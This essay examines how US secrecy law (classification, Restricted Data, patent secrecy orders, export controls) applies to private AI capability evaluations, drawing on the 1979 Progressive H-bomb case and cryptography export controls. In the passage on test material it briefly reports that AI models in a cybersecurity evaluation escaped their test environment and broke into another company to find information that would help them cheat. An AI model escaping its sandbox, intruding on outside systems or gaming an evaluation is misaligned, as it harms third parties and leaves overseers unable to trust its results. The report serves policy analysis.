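# Why state secrecy regimes fit poorly with privately developed, openly studied AI models

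## What secrecy law controls and what testing an AI model produces

State secrecy is the set of laws and practices a government uses to restrict knowledge it considers dangerous to spread. In the United States it includes the classification of government information, a separate regime for nuclear-weapons data, secrecy orders on patent applications, export controls, and the agreements people sign before they see secret material. Congress wrote the nuclear and patent rules in the decade after the Second World War, when the secrets it worried about came mostly from government programmes.

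Private companies train most of the leading AI models, known as frontier models, and sell access to them around the world. Company staff, government institutes and outside researchers test the models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone build a weapon. These tests can produce knowledge that a government would like to keep secret. Whether US law allows this depends on what the knowledge is and who holds it.

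### Classification

Classification, in the US sense, is a power of the executive branch over its own information. President Obama set out the current rules in December 2009 in Executive Order 13526, which the White House's *21st Century Government* page reproduces. Section 1.1 has four conditions, and all four must hold:

- An official with written authority to classify makes the decision.
- The US government owns the information, produced it or had it produced, or controls it.
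- It falls within one of eight subject categories.
- The official has reason to expect that unauthorised disclosure would damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

For AI the second condition matters most. If a company uses its own money to find that its commercial model can break into the software of a power grid, the government neither owns nor controls that finding, so the order does not apply. Even the order's definition of "information" covers only knowledge that meets the ownership test. The finding would fit the subject categories, which include scientific and technological matters relating to national security and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure, and an official could describe the damage without much trouble.

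Under section 1.7, officials may not classify basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security". This probably protects few of the findings at issue here, because a test of a model's ability to write attacks is clearly related to national security. Officials also may not classify information to hide an error, spare an organisation embarrassment or restrain competition. They may, however, classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals something that the items do not reveal separately. An agency that gathered public test results on twenty models and drew a new conclusion from them could in principle classify the conclusion.

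Under the order, a person may see classified information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement and they have a need to know. The order's sanctions range from a reprimand to loss of access and apply to government employees, contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees. Criminal penalties come from separate statutes. The official who classifies information sets a date or event for its declassification. If the official cannot identify an earlier date, the period is ten years, or up to 25 for more sensitive information. Most records of historical value are automatically declassified after 25 years, though exemptions can extend this to 50 or 75 years, and longer for a few subjects such as key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. A leak does not end classification, and the industrial security rule in *§ 117.13 Classification*,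 published in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), requires contractors to keep protecting leaked information even after it has become publicly available.

### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act governs nuclear-weapons information, and Executive Order 13526 does not change that. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page defines the information covered as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (the fissile material used in weapons and reactors), or the use of that material to produce energy. The definition applies no matter who owns the data, and the data are secret without any official having to decide so. Lawyers call such information "born secret", a doctrine that came before a court in 1979.

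Congress made the Act broad deliberately. According to *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, an Energy Department booklet hosted by FAS, Congress thought nuclear weapons so uniquely destructive that it wanted firm government control over every aspect of the technology for making them. Data that a private person works out alone can therefore fall under the Act, and the industrial security rule refers to "privately generated" Restricted Data, which the Energy Department may classify. In principle, an accurate weapon design that a chatbot puts together for a curious user can also fall under the Act.

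Restricted Data has no expiry date. Information keeps that status until the Energy Department, successor to the Atomic Energy Commission in this role, determines that publishing it would carry no undue risk. *Policy of Commission*, the statutory text on govinfo, requires the Defense Department to agree if the data relate mainly to the military use of atomic weapons, and the President decides if the two departments differ. The text allows exchanges with other nations only under formal agreements, but it also sets a policy of encouraging the free interchange of scientific ideas about atomic energy. Even the strictest US secrecy regime therefore requires continuing review of what can be released.

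### Invention secrecy

Review under the Invention Secrecy Act begins with a patent application. According to govinfo's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, the Commissioner of Patents shows an application to the defence agencies if the Commissioner thinks publishing it might harm national security. If an agency concludes that it would, the Commissioner must withhold the patent and order the applicant to keep the invention secret, even if the government has no property interest in it. In the 1970s, the government used this power on cryptographers who worked outside government.

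An order lasts one year, and the Commissioner renews it for another year each time the agency affirms that the national interest still requires it. Orders in force during a war last until one year after hostilities end, and those in force during a declared national emergency last until six months after the emergency ends. The applicant can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation. If the applicant and the agency cannot agree on a settlement, the agency may pay no more than 75 per cent of the sum it considers just. An applicant who violates the order by publishing may forfeit the invention and every claim against the United States based on it.

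The Act can restrict purely private knowledge, but only after the inventor submits it to the government. A firm that instead keeps a method as a trade secret or writes a blog post about it never triggers the Act.

### Export controls

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before goods, software or technical knowledge go abroad or to foreign nationals. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the main rules for civilian and dual-use items, the Export Administration Regulations, while the State Department runs a parallel set for military items. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the regulations cover every item in the United States and every item of US origin anywhere, apart from a list of exclusions. An exporter needs a licence only where a further rule requires one for that item, destination or user.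 Information comes under the regulations only if it counts as "technology", which broadly means information necessary to develop, produce or use something.

When someone releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country, a "deemed export". *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, written by Law Reform Institute researchers for Just Security, notes that a transfer to a Canadian in Canada may need no licence, while the same transfer to a South African in the United States may trigger the deemed-export rule. The rule affects AI companies more than most because they employ many foreign nationals, who may work with internal models that lack the safeguards of the public versions.

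Two exclusions remove a great deal from the regulations' scope. The first covers technology and software made available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination. Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, an open internet posting is enough, and so is submitting a manuscript to a journal's reviewers or a conference's organisers, provided the author intends the work to become public. Some encryption software and computer files for making firearms stay under control even when published. The second exclusion covers fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national-security reasons. BIS notes that once a researcher or company decides to hold a result back as proprietary, the result becomes subject to the regulations if it is otherwise within their scope.

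Export control works in nearly the opposite way to classification. It applies to work a company keeps private and stops applying once the company makes that work available to everyone. This suits the aim of stopping a company from supplying a technology to a particular buyer, but it does little to keep a finding from the public when the finder wants to publish.

Model outputs are a harder case. The Law Reform Institute researchers argue that a model's reply is not "published" merely because the public can use the model, since the reply goes to one user and may combine scattered facts into something no source contained. They asked models from four leading US developers plain questions, without trying to bypass safeguards, and every model produced information in at least one category that would likely count as controlled military data. They treat this only as a proof of concept, because nobody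 built the items to check whether the answers were right. They interpret the law to mean that the developer is probably the exporter when a closed model gives such an answer to a user abroad. When the researchers wrote, neither responsible agency had issued authoritative guidance on the question.

### Contracts and clearances

The remaining way to impose secrecy is by agreement. A company that wants classified government work accepts the industrial security rule, which the eCFR (2020) describes as covering classified information that the government discloses to contractors or that contractors develop. The contract comes with a specification of which elements need protection. When the work ends, the company must return the government's material, although it may usually keep copies for two years under the same terms. Employees who restate classified information in a new document must copy the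 classification markings to it.

The same rule limits the government's power to classify what a contractor discovers on its own account. Information that a contractor originates outside a classified contract can be classified only if it incorporates classified information to which the contractor already had access, and only if the government owns it at least in part, produced it, had it produced, or controls it. A contractor who thinks a new result may need classifying must protect it and submit it to the interested agency, which has 30 days to decide under Executive Order 13526. A defence contractor with many cleared staff can therefore use public material and its own money to make an alarming discovery that no official has the power to classify.

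### What an evaluation yields

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would enable serious harm. Carter Musheno, an intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, writes in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that a skill becomes a dangerous capability when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". The evaluator therefore has to specify the harm, the person who might cause it and the tools that person already has. Such a test uses or produces four kinds of information, and the argument over secrecy goes wrong when people treat them as the same.

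A *capability finding* is a test result that states what a model can do and how reliably. It is usually short and contains no recipe. Musheno cites a study in which non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. He also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, that found no significant effect on whether people could complete a multi-stage procedure. Neither finding would help anyone grow a virus, though the first might encourage someone to try. Both matter to a health ministry deciding what to guard.

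*Test material* is the set of questions, tasks and answer keys. It also includes working attacks that a model writes during a test, since a saved solution serves as an answer key. Test material can be hazardous in itself, because a good test of help with biological weapons has to contain hard steps and their correct solutions. Another reason to keep it closed is that testing a model that has seen the answers reveals little about its ability. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face. By OpenAI's preliminary account, they were looking for information that would help them cheat.

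*Elicitation* is the prompting, tools and further training that evaluators use to bring out the most a model can do. Musheno notes that performance varies substantially with prompts, tools, time and the user's expertise, so a finding means little without knowing how the evaluators obtained it. A weak result may only show that they did not try hard enough. He wants developers to disclose enough for auditors to check their methods, but not to publish instructions that would enable misuse. This is difficult because the details an auditor needs to repeat a test are often the ones someone would want in order to misuse the model.

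*Weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model. Law Reform Institute researchers point out that anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's restrictions, alter it for malicious ends or study it to build a competitor. Weights are files, so a company can restrict access to them. Of the four, they most resemble the objects that secrecy law was developed to protect, at least until a developer publishes them, as some do with open-weight models.

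### An invented example

Suppose a Seattle company called Lindgate tests its new model on 50 pieces of software with known flaws. With a particular combination of prompts and tools, the model writes working attacks on 31 of them. Lindgate has no government contracts, and none of its staff have seen classified material. It has the test result, the tasks and attacks, a description of the set-up, and the model's weights. Which US legal controls apply to them?

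| Lindgate's information | Before it tells the government | After a voluntary report | Under a classified contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability finding (31 of 50) | Probably none | Classification can cover what the agency itself writes | Classification, if the contract's guidance covers it |
| Test material, including the attacks | Export control, if the rules cover that kind of code | The same, and classification of the agency's own analysis | Classification, above all for tasks that the agency supplies |
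| Elicitation method | Export control, if it counts as technology; invention secrecy, if Lindgate applies for a patent | The same, and classification of the agency's own analysis | Classification, if the method draws on classified material |
| Weights | Export control, unless Lindgate publishes them | No change | No change, unless the government acquires or controls the model |

A worried official would most want to keep the finding secret, but it is also the hardest item to control. "It succeeded on 31 of 50" is probably not "technology" under the export regulations, because nobody needs the number to build or use anything. The attack code is more likely to be controlled, and if a foreign engineer reads controlled technical details of it in the Seattle office, Lindgate may have made a deemed export. Yet Lindgate could take most of the folder outside the regulations by posting it on an open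 website, even though a secrecy regime exists to prevent such publication.

Voluntarily reporting a result to the government does not by itself meet the ownership condition for classification. A NASA rule covers a similar situation, although it concerns proposals from contractors and not AI. Under GPO's *§ 1203.405 Proprietary information* (2011), NASA may examine a company's proprietary information to see whether it merits classification. If NASA declines to fund the proposal but believes the information should be classified if it were under government jurisdiction, it should tell the company why the information should be safeguarded. (CustomsMobile's *§ 1203.405*, a copy checked in May 2025, has the same wording.) NASA should also identify the interested government agency and instruct the company to protect the proposal as though it were classified until that agency gives an advisory opinion.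 An agency could ask Lindgate for similar restraint, but Lindgate has submitted no proposal. Even if the agency classified its own memo about the model, Lindgate could still publish the underlying result.

If the agency hires Lindgate to run the test, supplies classified tasks and clears the staff, the company produces the results for the government, so the ownership condition is met. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 ordered a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities, so the government's own test also meets that condition. The order does not bind a Lindgate customer who tries the same model on the same 50 programs and has signed no agreement with the agency.

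The answer would differ again if Lindgate had tested for nuclear-weapons knowledge. An accurate design in the model's output could be Restricted Data as soon as it appeared, even without a contract, report or patent application.

### Six conditions of workable secrecy

Although these instruments differ, they share six main assumptions about the knowledge they protect. Together, these assumptions can serve as conditions for workable secrecy.

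1. **The state controls the information.** Executive Order 13526 makes this an express requirement. Contracts and patent applications bring private knowledge within the government's reach, and for nuclear weapons Congress claimed control by statute, whoever did the work.

2. **Few people hold it, and they are under a duty of silence.** Clearances and nondisclosure agreements depend on an agency knowing who has the secret. That is feasible for a weapons laboratory. It is much less so for a product with millions of users.

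3. **Finding it again is costly.** Independent discovery of something that another party keeps secret, or rediscovery, defeats secrecy without any leak. Enriching uranium takes an industrial plant, whereas repeating Lindgate's test takes access to the model and some skill in prompting it.

4. **One government can bind everyone likely to find it.** A US secrecy order has little hold over a laboratory in London or Beijing that tests the same model, or a comparable one of its own.

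5. **It stays sensitive for longer than a review takes.** The 30-day decision on a contractor's submission, the one-year secrecy order and the ten-year default for classified documents all presuppose knowledge that ages slowly. If a capability is new in March and commonplace by August, even a prompt decision may protect it for only a few months.

6. **The public can reasonably do without it.** Few people need to know how a warhead works. A hospital whose software a model can break into has an immediate use for that fact, and so does the company that wrote the software. Executive Order 13526 does allow officials to declassify information when the public interest in disclosure outweighs the damage, but it treats such cases as exceptional. With findings about widely used AI models they may be fairly common.

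## The hydrogen-bomb article of 1979

In March 1979 the US government asked a court to stop a magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The author had no security clearance and no access to Restricted Data, the nuclear-weapons information that the Atomic Energy Act treats as secret no matter who produces it. *United States v. Progressive* remains the only case to test whether that rule lets the government stop a private person from publishing his own work.

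### How Morland wrote the article

*The Progressive* was a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. Its editors thought secrecy was preventing a proper public debate about nuclear weapons. In 1978 they commissioned Howard Morland, a freelance writer and former Air Force pilot who had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. According to the Kirkus review of his later book, he pieced together the hydrogen bomb's design from encyclopedia articles, college physics books, technical articles, interviews with scientists and government-approved visits to weapons plants. Wilson (2021) points out in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* that one of the encyclopedia articles was by Edward Teller, who had helped invent the bomb.

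According to Judge Robert Warren in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy on 27 February and asked it to check the technical accuracy. Officials decided that a significant portion was Restricted Data. They asked the editors not to publish it, then offered to help rewrite the secret passages so that the rest could appear. The magazine refused on 7 March. The government sued the next day, and on 9 March Warren temporarily barred publication.

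The government did not need to show that anyone had leaked anything. *'Born Classified'* (Goodale, 1979), a column by a New York Times Company executive, quotes the government's briefs. In them, the government argued that Morland's own work could be Restricted Data from the start, because Congress wanted to prevent disclosure before the government had a chance to assess the information. In a later brief, it called this unsurprising, since Congress had made the production of fissile material a government monopoly in the same Act. The government also argued that even if many of the facts were public, nobody had published them in this combination. Goodale replied that every invention combines public facts, so on this theory any invention in the atomic field would immediately become government property.

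### What the government had to prove

A prior restraint is a government order that stops speech before the public can see it, whereas a prosecution comes after publication. US courts presume prior restraints unconstitutional.

The Supreme Court described a narrow exception in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). It said that in wartime a government might prevent publication of the sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops. Forty years later the Nixon administration tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of decisions about the Vietnam War. The Court refused by six votes to three. The justices in the majority disagreed about when the government could block publication, but Goodale and Warren both applied Justice Stewart's test. Under that test, the government must show that publication will "surely result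 in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Showing that the information is secret or that officials are worried about it is not enough.

In the *Progressive* case, unlike the Pentagon Papers case, the government could rely on a statute that expressly allows injunctions. That statute, the Atomic Energy Act, forbids anyone to communicate, transmit or disclose Restricted Data with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. Goodale doubted that "communicate" included "publish", because a judge had rejected that reading of similar words in the Espionage Act, but Warren held that it did.

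### Warren's reasoning

The experts disagreed about how much was already public. Theodore Postol, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory, swore that any competent physicist could derive the information from Teller's encyclopedia article. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the bomb, swore that the public literature did not reveal the design. Warren ruled on the basis of written statements, without letting either side cross-examine the other's experts. He found that the article contained vital concepts that were not public, and he gave weight to the skill it had taken to pick out the relevant facts.

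Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb requires a large industrial base and a team of capable scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work. The defendants said that other countries would get the bomb eventually. Warren answered that timing can matter, citing Germany's V-1 and V-2 weapons, which came too late to change the outcome of the Second World War. He also saw no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

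The judge based his decision on a "disparity of risk": someone could later correct the error if he wrongly silenced the magazine, but he might help cause a nuclear war if he wrongly allowed publication. He therefore treated publishing the article like publishing troop movements in wartime. After offering both sides mediation, he granted a preliminary injunction, to his knowledge the first of its kind against a publication in US history.

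Warren said that the government had met Stewart's test, but his own findings make this doubtful. Stewart required that damage "surely" follow, while Warren found only that the article "could" help a country develop a hydrogen bomb faster. The government claimed only that publication would substantially increase the risk of proliferation. With nuclear war, it is reasonable to weigh a modest probability against an enormous harm, but that standard is looser than Stewart's.

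### How the secret came out

The editors and Morland refused security clearances because the required agreements would have restricted what they could publish. Their lawyers accepted clearances and then could not tell their clients what they had learned. In June, after a researcher found a detailed weapons report on the shelves of the Los Alamos library, the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction. He refused, reasoning that officials had declassified the material by mistake. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, his opinion was classified and the defendants could not get permission to read it.

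The lawsuit also gave information away. In April, scientists at Argonne wrote to Senator John Glenn to complain that the government's court statements had in effect confirmed that Morland's design was substantially right. The Energy Department classified the letter, but seven newspapers published it.

Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby. On 27 August he wrote to Senator Charles Percy describing a design he had worked out from public sources, without having seen Morland's article, and he gave copies of the letter to several newspapers. The Energy Department declared the letter classified and obtained an order against the *Daily Californian*, a student paper in Berkeley. On 16 September another paper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed the letter.

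The government then abandoned the case, saying there was nothing left to protect. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeals on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), and Morland's article appeared in the November issue. A year later the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone. No higher court ever decided whether Congress can make a private person's own ideas secret, and Warren's ruling does not bind other courts.

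Several of the conditions for workable secrecy were met. Congress had claimed control of the information by statute, a weapon design stays sensitive for decades, and Warren, at least, thought the public did not need it. But people outside the weapons programme could work out the central ideas with modest resources, and they had never agreed to keep them secret. An injunction against one magazine did not stop a hobbyist 2,000 miles away or a newspaper in the same city from disclosing them.

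Congress held hearings and kept the law. In December 1980 the House Committee on Government Operations published *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*, which dealt with Restricted Data alongside invention secrecy and cryptography. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows government secrecy, wrote in 2021 that the government had last classified privately generated nuclear information in 2001. In a later case, the Energy Department asked the physicist Kenneth Ford to make extensive changes to his history of the hydrogen bomb but did not try to block it, according to the Federation's *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections* (2015). News of the dispute turned the book into something of a bestseller.

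### Proposals to apply the rule to AI

Lindgate, the invented Seattle company, could publish its score of 31 out of 50 because the government neither owned nor controlled the score. With a "born secret" statute for AI, Congress could make certain findings secret from the moment anyone obtains them, even if the government doesn't own or control them. Lindgate would then break the law by posting its own score.

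The closest published proposal is *Governing AI R&D*, by Mark and Scher (2025). They work at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, two organisations concerned with dangers from advanced AI. They describe a scheme, with the Atomic Energy Act as its precedent, in which agencies could classify sensitive AI research even when private scientists did the work. They focus on the scientific advances behind powerful models and say little about test results. They consider the policy sound but do not argue for prioritising it over others. They warn that it would be a "classic prior restraint", so its survival might depend on persuading a court that AI acting against human intentions poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They expect a licensing system for model releases to fare better in court.

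In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Zhang and Henderson argue that the Act may already apply to some models. If a chatbot explains how to build a nuclear bomb, it may be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled the answer from public sources as Morland did. A company that runs a closed model can filter the answers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret. Filters are much harder to enforce on an open-weight model, and Zhang and Henderson think its weights might be born secret too. If so, everyone who had downloaded the model would possess Restricted Data.

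Zhang and Henderson also point out that under the Act's "reason to believe" requirement, a developer's public warnings about nuclear risks may become evidence against it, which gives companies a reason to say less. They want the government to publish clear thresholds and a process that small developers can use. But they doubt that restricting information is the right approach if ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets.

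Two bills in Congress would, as described, help the government learn what AI models can do without making a company's findings secret from birth. The ATOMIC Act would have the Energy Department's laboratories test advanced models for nuclear risks, according to *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), an announcement from Jacobs's office. KSL NewsRadio reports that the bill's definition of an "AI nuclear incident" includes a model generating Restricted Data. The Secure AI Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to certain frontier models, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*.

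### What an AI statute would have to define

The nuclear definition begins with "all data" about atomic weapons. A drafter who wanted an equivalent for AI would have to settle at least these points:

- which capabilities count, and in which models;
- how reliably a model must perform, with what prompts and tools and in whose hands;
- whether the secret is the score, the test material, the method or the weights;
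- whether a model "communicates" a secret when it answers a customer;
- what a person must know before publishing becomes a crime;
- who can release the information, and how quickly.

If Congress copied the breadth of the nuclear law and covered "all data concerning the use of AI to attack computer systems", a bank that asked a chatbot to check its own software for holes would produce secret data every time the chatbot found one. If Congress instead covered only models that succeed on more than half of a standard set of programs, Lindgate's result of 31 out of 50 would be secret. But its engineers could have published a result about the same model if they had stopped after simple prompting, when it had succeeded on only 12.

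A weapon design is easier to define than an AI capability because it describes a particular kind of object with one main use. Warren could ask whether any public source correctly described the type of design in US weapons. A capability is not a fixed object, since it depends on the model, the task, the tools and the user's skill. The skill that lets an attacker find a flaw in software often also lets the software's owner fix it.

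Nuclear secrecy had a milder form of this problem. Wilson's review of Alex Wellerstein's history of the subject describes how the government tried to separate dangerous weapons knowledge from safe civilian knowledge and found the boundary unstable. From the 1960s, companies working on centrifuges and laser fusion kept running into weapons secrets. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, set up a task force on secrecy in late 1969. The task force concluded that classification is most useful close to design and production, and less useful for research. By that standard, working attack code is a better candidate for secrecy than an attack's success rate.

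### What defenders of nuclear secrecy reply

Defenders of nuclear secrecy can answer that it only had to cause delay, because a country also needed scarce fissile material and an industrial base to build a bomb. Mark and Scher observe that nine states are confirmed to have nuclear weapons, while no widely publicised report shows that a non-state group has one. They acknowledge that secrecy may have contributed to this only indirectly.

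A wartime episode supports keeping even a short result secret, including one that doesn't explain how to build anything. In 1940 physicists in the United States, following a campaign by Leo Szilard, withheld a measurement indicating that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Withholding that one measurement may have changed the course of the German programme. Keeping a finding about an AI model's capabilities secret could matter in the same way if a rival could use it to decide which line of work to pursue. But secrecy protects less when the model is public, because any customer can try the model to see what it can do, whereas German physicists had to repeat an experiment that was easy to get wrong.

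Mark and Scher compare advanced chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. If the comparison holds, secrecy makes most sense for new training methods, because a rival would need both the method and a large supply of chips. It makes less sense for findings about a model already on sale, since the buyer needs neither. After the war, Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, preferred to focus control on nuclear materials more than on documents.

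An AI statute would also face Stewart's test if the government used it to stop publication. Lindgate's score would probably fail that test, because software owners can repair many of the flaws and need to know that they should. The government would have a better case for blocking detailed attacks on systems that nobody can quickly repair. It could avoid the test by prosecuting after publication. In 1979 the Atomic Energy Act carried up to ten years in prison for disclosing Restricted Data with reason to believe it would harm the country. A similar penalty would probably keep most American AI companies quiet, but it would also silence those with a warning that software owners could use.

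## Export controls on cryptography, 1976 to 2000

Cryptography is the science of secret writing. Until the 1970s, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), the US government classified the most advanced techniques and kept them largely for military, diplomatic and intelligence use. Then university researchers began to publish strong methods of their own. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, tried for the next quarter of a century to slow the spread of these methods, and gave up most of the effort in January 2000. An official who wants to keep a commercial AI model's capabilities secret faces a similar problem, because private people hold the knowledge, businesses need it and foreigners can use it.

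### A secret that other people found again

Two people who wanted to exchange secret messages once had to share a secret key beforehand, often by courier. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that in the 1960s everyone at GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, thought this was unavoidable. He changed his mind after reading a 1944 report by Bell Telephone Laboratories. Its unknown author proposed that the person receiving a phone call add noise to the line to drown out the speaker for any eavesdropper. The receiver could then subtract the noise because they had made it. The callers needed no shared key because the receiver took part in the scrambling.

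Ellis proved in 1970 that written messages could in theory work the same way. In November 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method, and a few months later Malcolm Williamson found another. GCHQ kept all of this secret.

In November 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the simplest of Williamson's methods, which they had discovered independently. In April 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT wrote up a method now called RSA. Cocks's method is a special case of RSA.

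RSA is short enough to show with small numbers. The receiver picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33. She publishes 33 and a second number, 3. To send her the message "4", anyone can cube it to get 64, divide by 33 and send the remainder, 31. She raises 31 to the power of 7, a number she keeps secret, and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4. She calculated the 7 from her two primes, so an eavesdropper who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can calculate it too. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to split their product on an ordinary computer.

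GCHQ said nothing publicly until 1997, according to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. As far as anyone knows, nobody leaked the secret. Public researchers rediscovered it about six years after Ellis's proof and a little over three years after Cocks's paper. They also found a method that GCHQ had missed, though it proved weak. The third condition of workable secrecy, that rediscovery should be costly, failed here because researchers could do the work with talent and paper, without a factory.

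The NSA was unhappy with the Stanford paper. According to an internal NSA account quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in a history for Stanford's alumni magazine, Diffie and Hellman had used no classified material, but the agency "regarded the technique as classified". US law gave the agency no power to classify private work.

### Warnings, secrecy orders and voluntary review

In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the engineers' society that had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a conference at Cornell. He warned that the society and its authors might be breaking arms export law. Meyer gave only his home address. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, later cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own initiative. Stanford's lawyer advised Hellman that publication was legal, but added that if a court convicted him, the university could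 not pay his fine or go to jail for him. Hellman gave the talk in October on behalf of two students, who stood beside him on stage. By then *Scientific American* had described RSA, and 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report.

The government had a firmer legal basis for acting on patent applications. In the spring of 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, to keep his encryption device secret or risk a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. According to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), the office did not say how long the order would last or how Davida could appeal. Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle, who had designed a cheap voice scrambler, received a similar order. Reason's *Data Privacy* says they worked evenings and weekends in a garage, using their own money.

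Secrecy orders were routine, with between 4,100 and 5,100 in force through most of the 1960s and 1970s, according to a U.S. Congress report. These two orders caused an uproar because the inventors protested publicly, and the government lifted both within months. Officials within the NSA had disagreed about the scrambler. *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (Schneier, 2021) reproduces part of an agency history in which a senior official says that so many similar systems were already public that it was "too late to try to close the door". Two technical directorates agreed that the invention should not be secret, but the operations directorate wanted the order.

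Inman next sought a law, modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, that would have restricted cryptographic research through a "born secret" rule for codes. The NSA's own history calls the bill "dead on arrival". Congress wanted fewer Pentagon restrictions on trade, and the Carter administration wanted to protect academic freedom.

In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review. It recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal, and that they remain free to ignore the NSA's requests. Davida, the only member to dissent, argued that nobody could separate basic research from knowledge about working systems, and that voluntary review might lead to compulsory review.

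By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers in this way, objected to two, and settled both cases with the authors. The National Research Council wrote in 1996 that the arrangement was still in effect and did not seem to have discouraged research. But Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" after about a decade, when the uses of cryptography multiplied.

According to Wallerstein, the review arrangement worked at first because only a few dozen people did the research, most of them knew each other, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The reviewing agency also understood the subject thoroughly and rarely found a problem. Researchers who test AI models for dangerous capabilities could perhaps have used a similar arrangement when there were a few dozen of them. It would be harder to run now that any customer can test a model and post the results.

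The NSA had sound reasons for wanting secrecy. It was designing code equipment to stay in service until 2030, and some machines still in use dated from just after the Second World War. A published breakthrough could weaken equipment that would take decades to replace. The fifth condition, that information should stay sensitive for longer than a review takes, clearly held. The sixth, that the public can do without the information, was already failing. Wallerstein acknowledges that businesses needed strong encryption against fraud and sabotage, so too much secrecy could harm national security.

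### Forty bits, 56 bits and 128 bits

The NSA had more success with products than with papers. In the mid-1970s the government adopted an IBM cipher as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, which banks and other businesses came to use widely. IBM's original version had a 128-bit key, which was shortened to 56 bits in the standard. Corrigan-Gibbs reports that the NSA had pressed IBM to cut it to 48 bits.

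A key is a string of ones and zeros, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. An attacker with no better method tries the keys one by one and, on average, finds the right one after trying half of them. A 56-bit key therefore takes 65,536 (2^16) times as long to find as a 40-bit key.

Through most of the 1990s the State Department treated encryption with keys longer than 40 bits as a munition, with exceptions for some uses such as banking, while software firms could export 40-bit products fairly easily. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 university computers. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, demonstrated a machine it had built for less than $250,000. The machine found a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours, after searching about a quarter of the possible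 keys.

That machine tested roughly 90 billion keys a second. If it could test every kind of key at that speed, the average search would take:

| Key length | Possible keys | Average search |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 6 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 thousand trillion | 4.6 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 6 × 10¹⁹ years |

The last figure is about four billion times the age of the universe. Even a billion machines, each a thousand times faster, would need about 60 million years. By 1998, a 40-bit key protected data from a curious colleague, a 56-bit key protected it from most criminals but not from any government, and a 128-bit key protected it from anyone who had to guess the key. Inman later described the aim in similar terms, as encryption good enough to protect individuals and companies from competitors but not from a country determined to break it.

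### How the controls came apart

Strong encryption spread abroad anyway. In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free program called PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), and other people soon posted it on the internet. From 1992 it used 128-bit keys. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. The export rules did not cover printed source code (the human-readable text of a program), so in 1997 PGP's supporters shipped the code to Europe as books, and volunteers there scanned thousands of pages into a computer.

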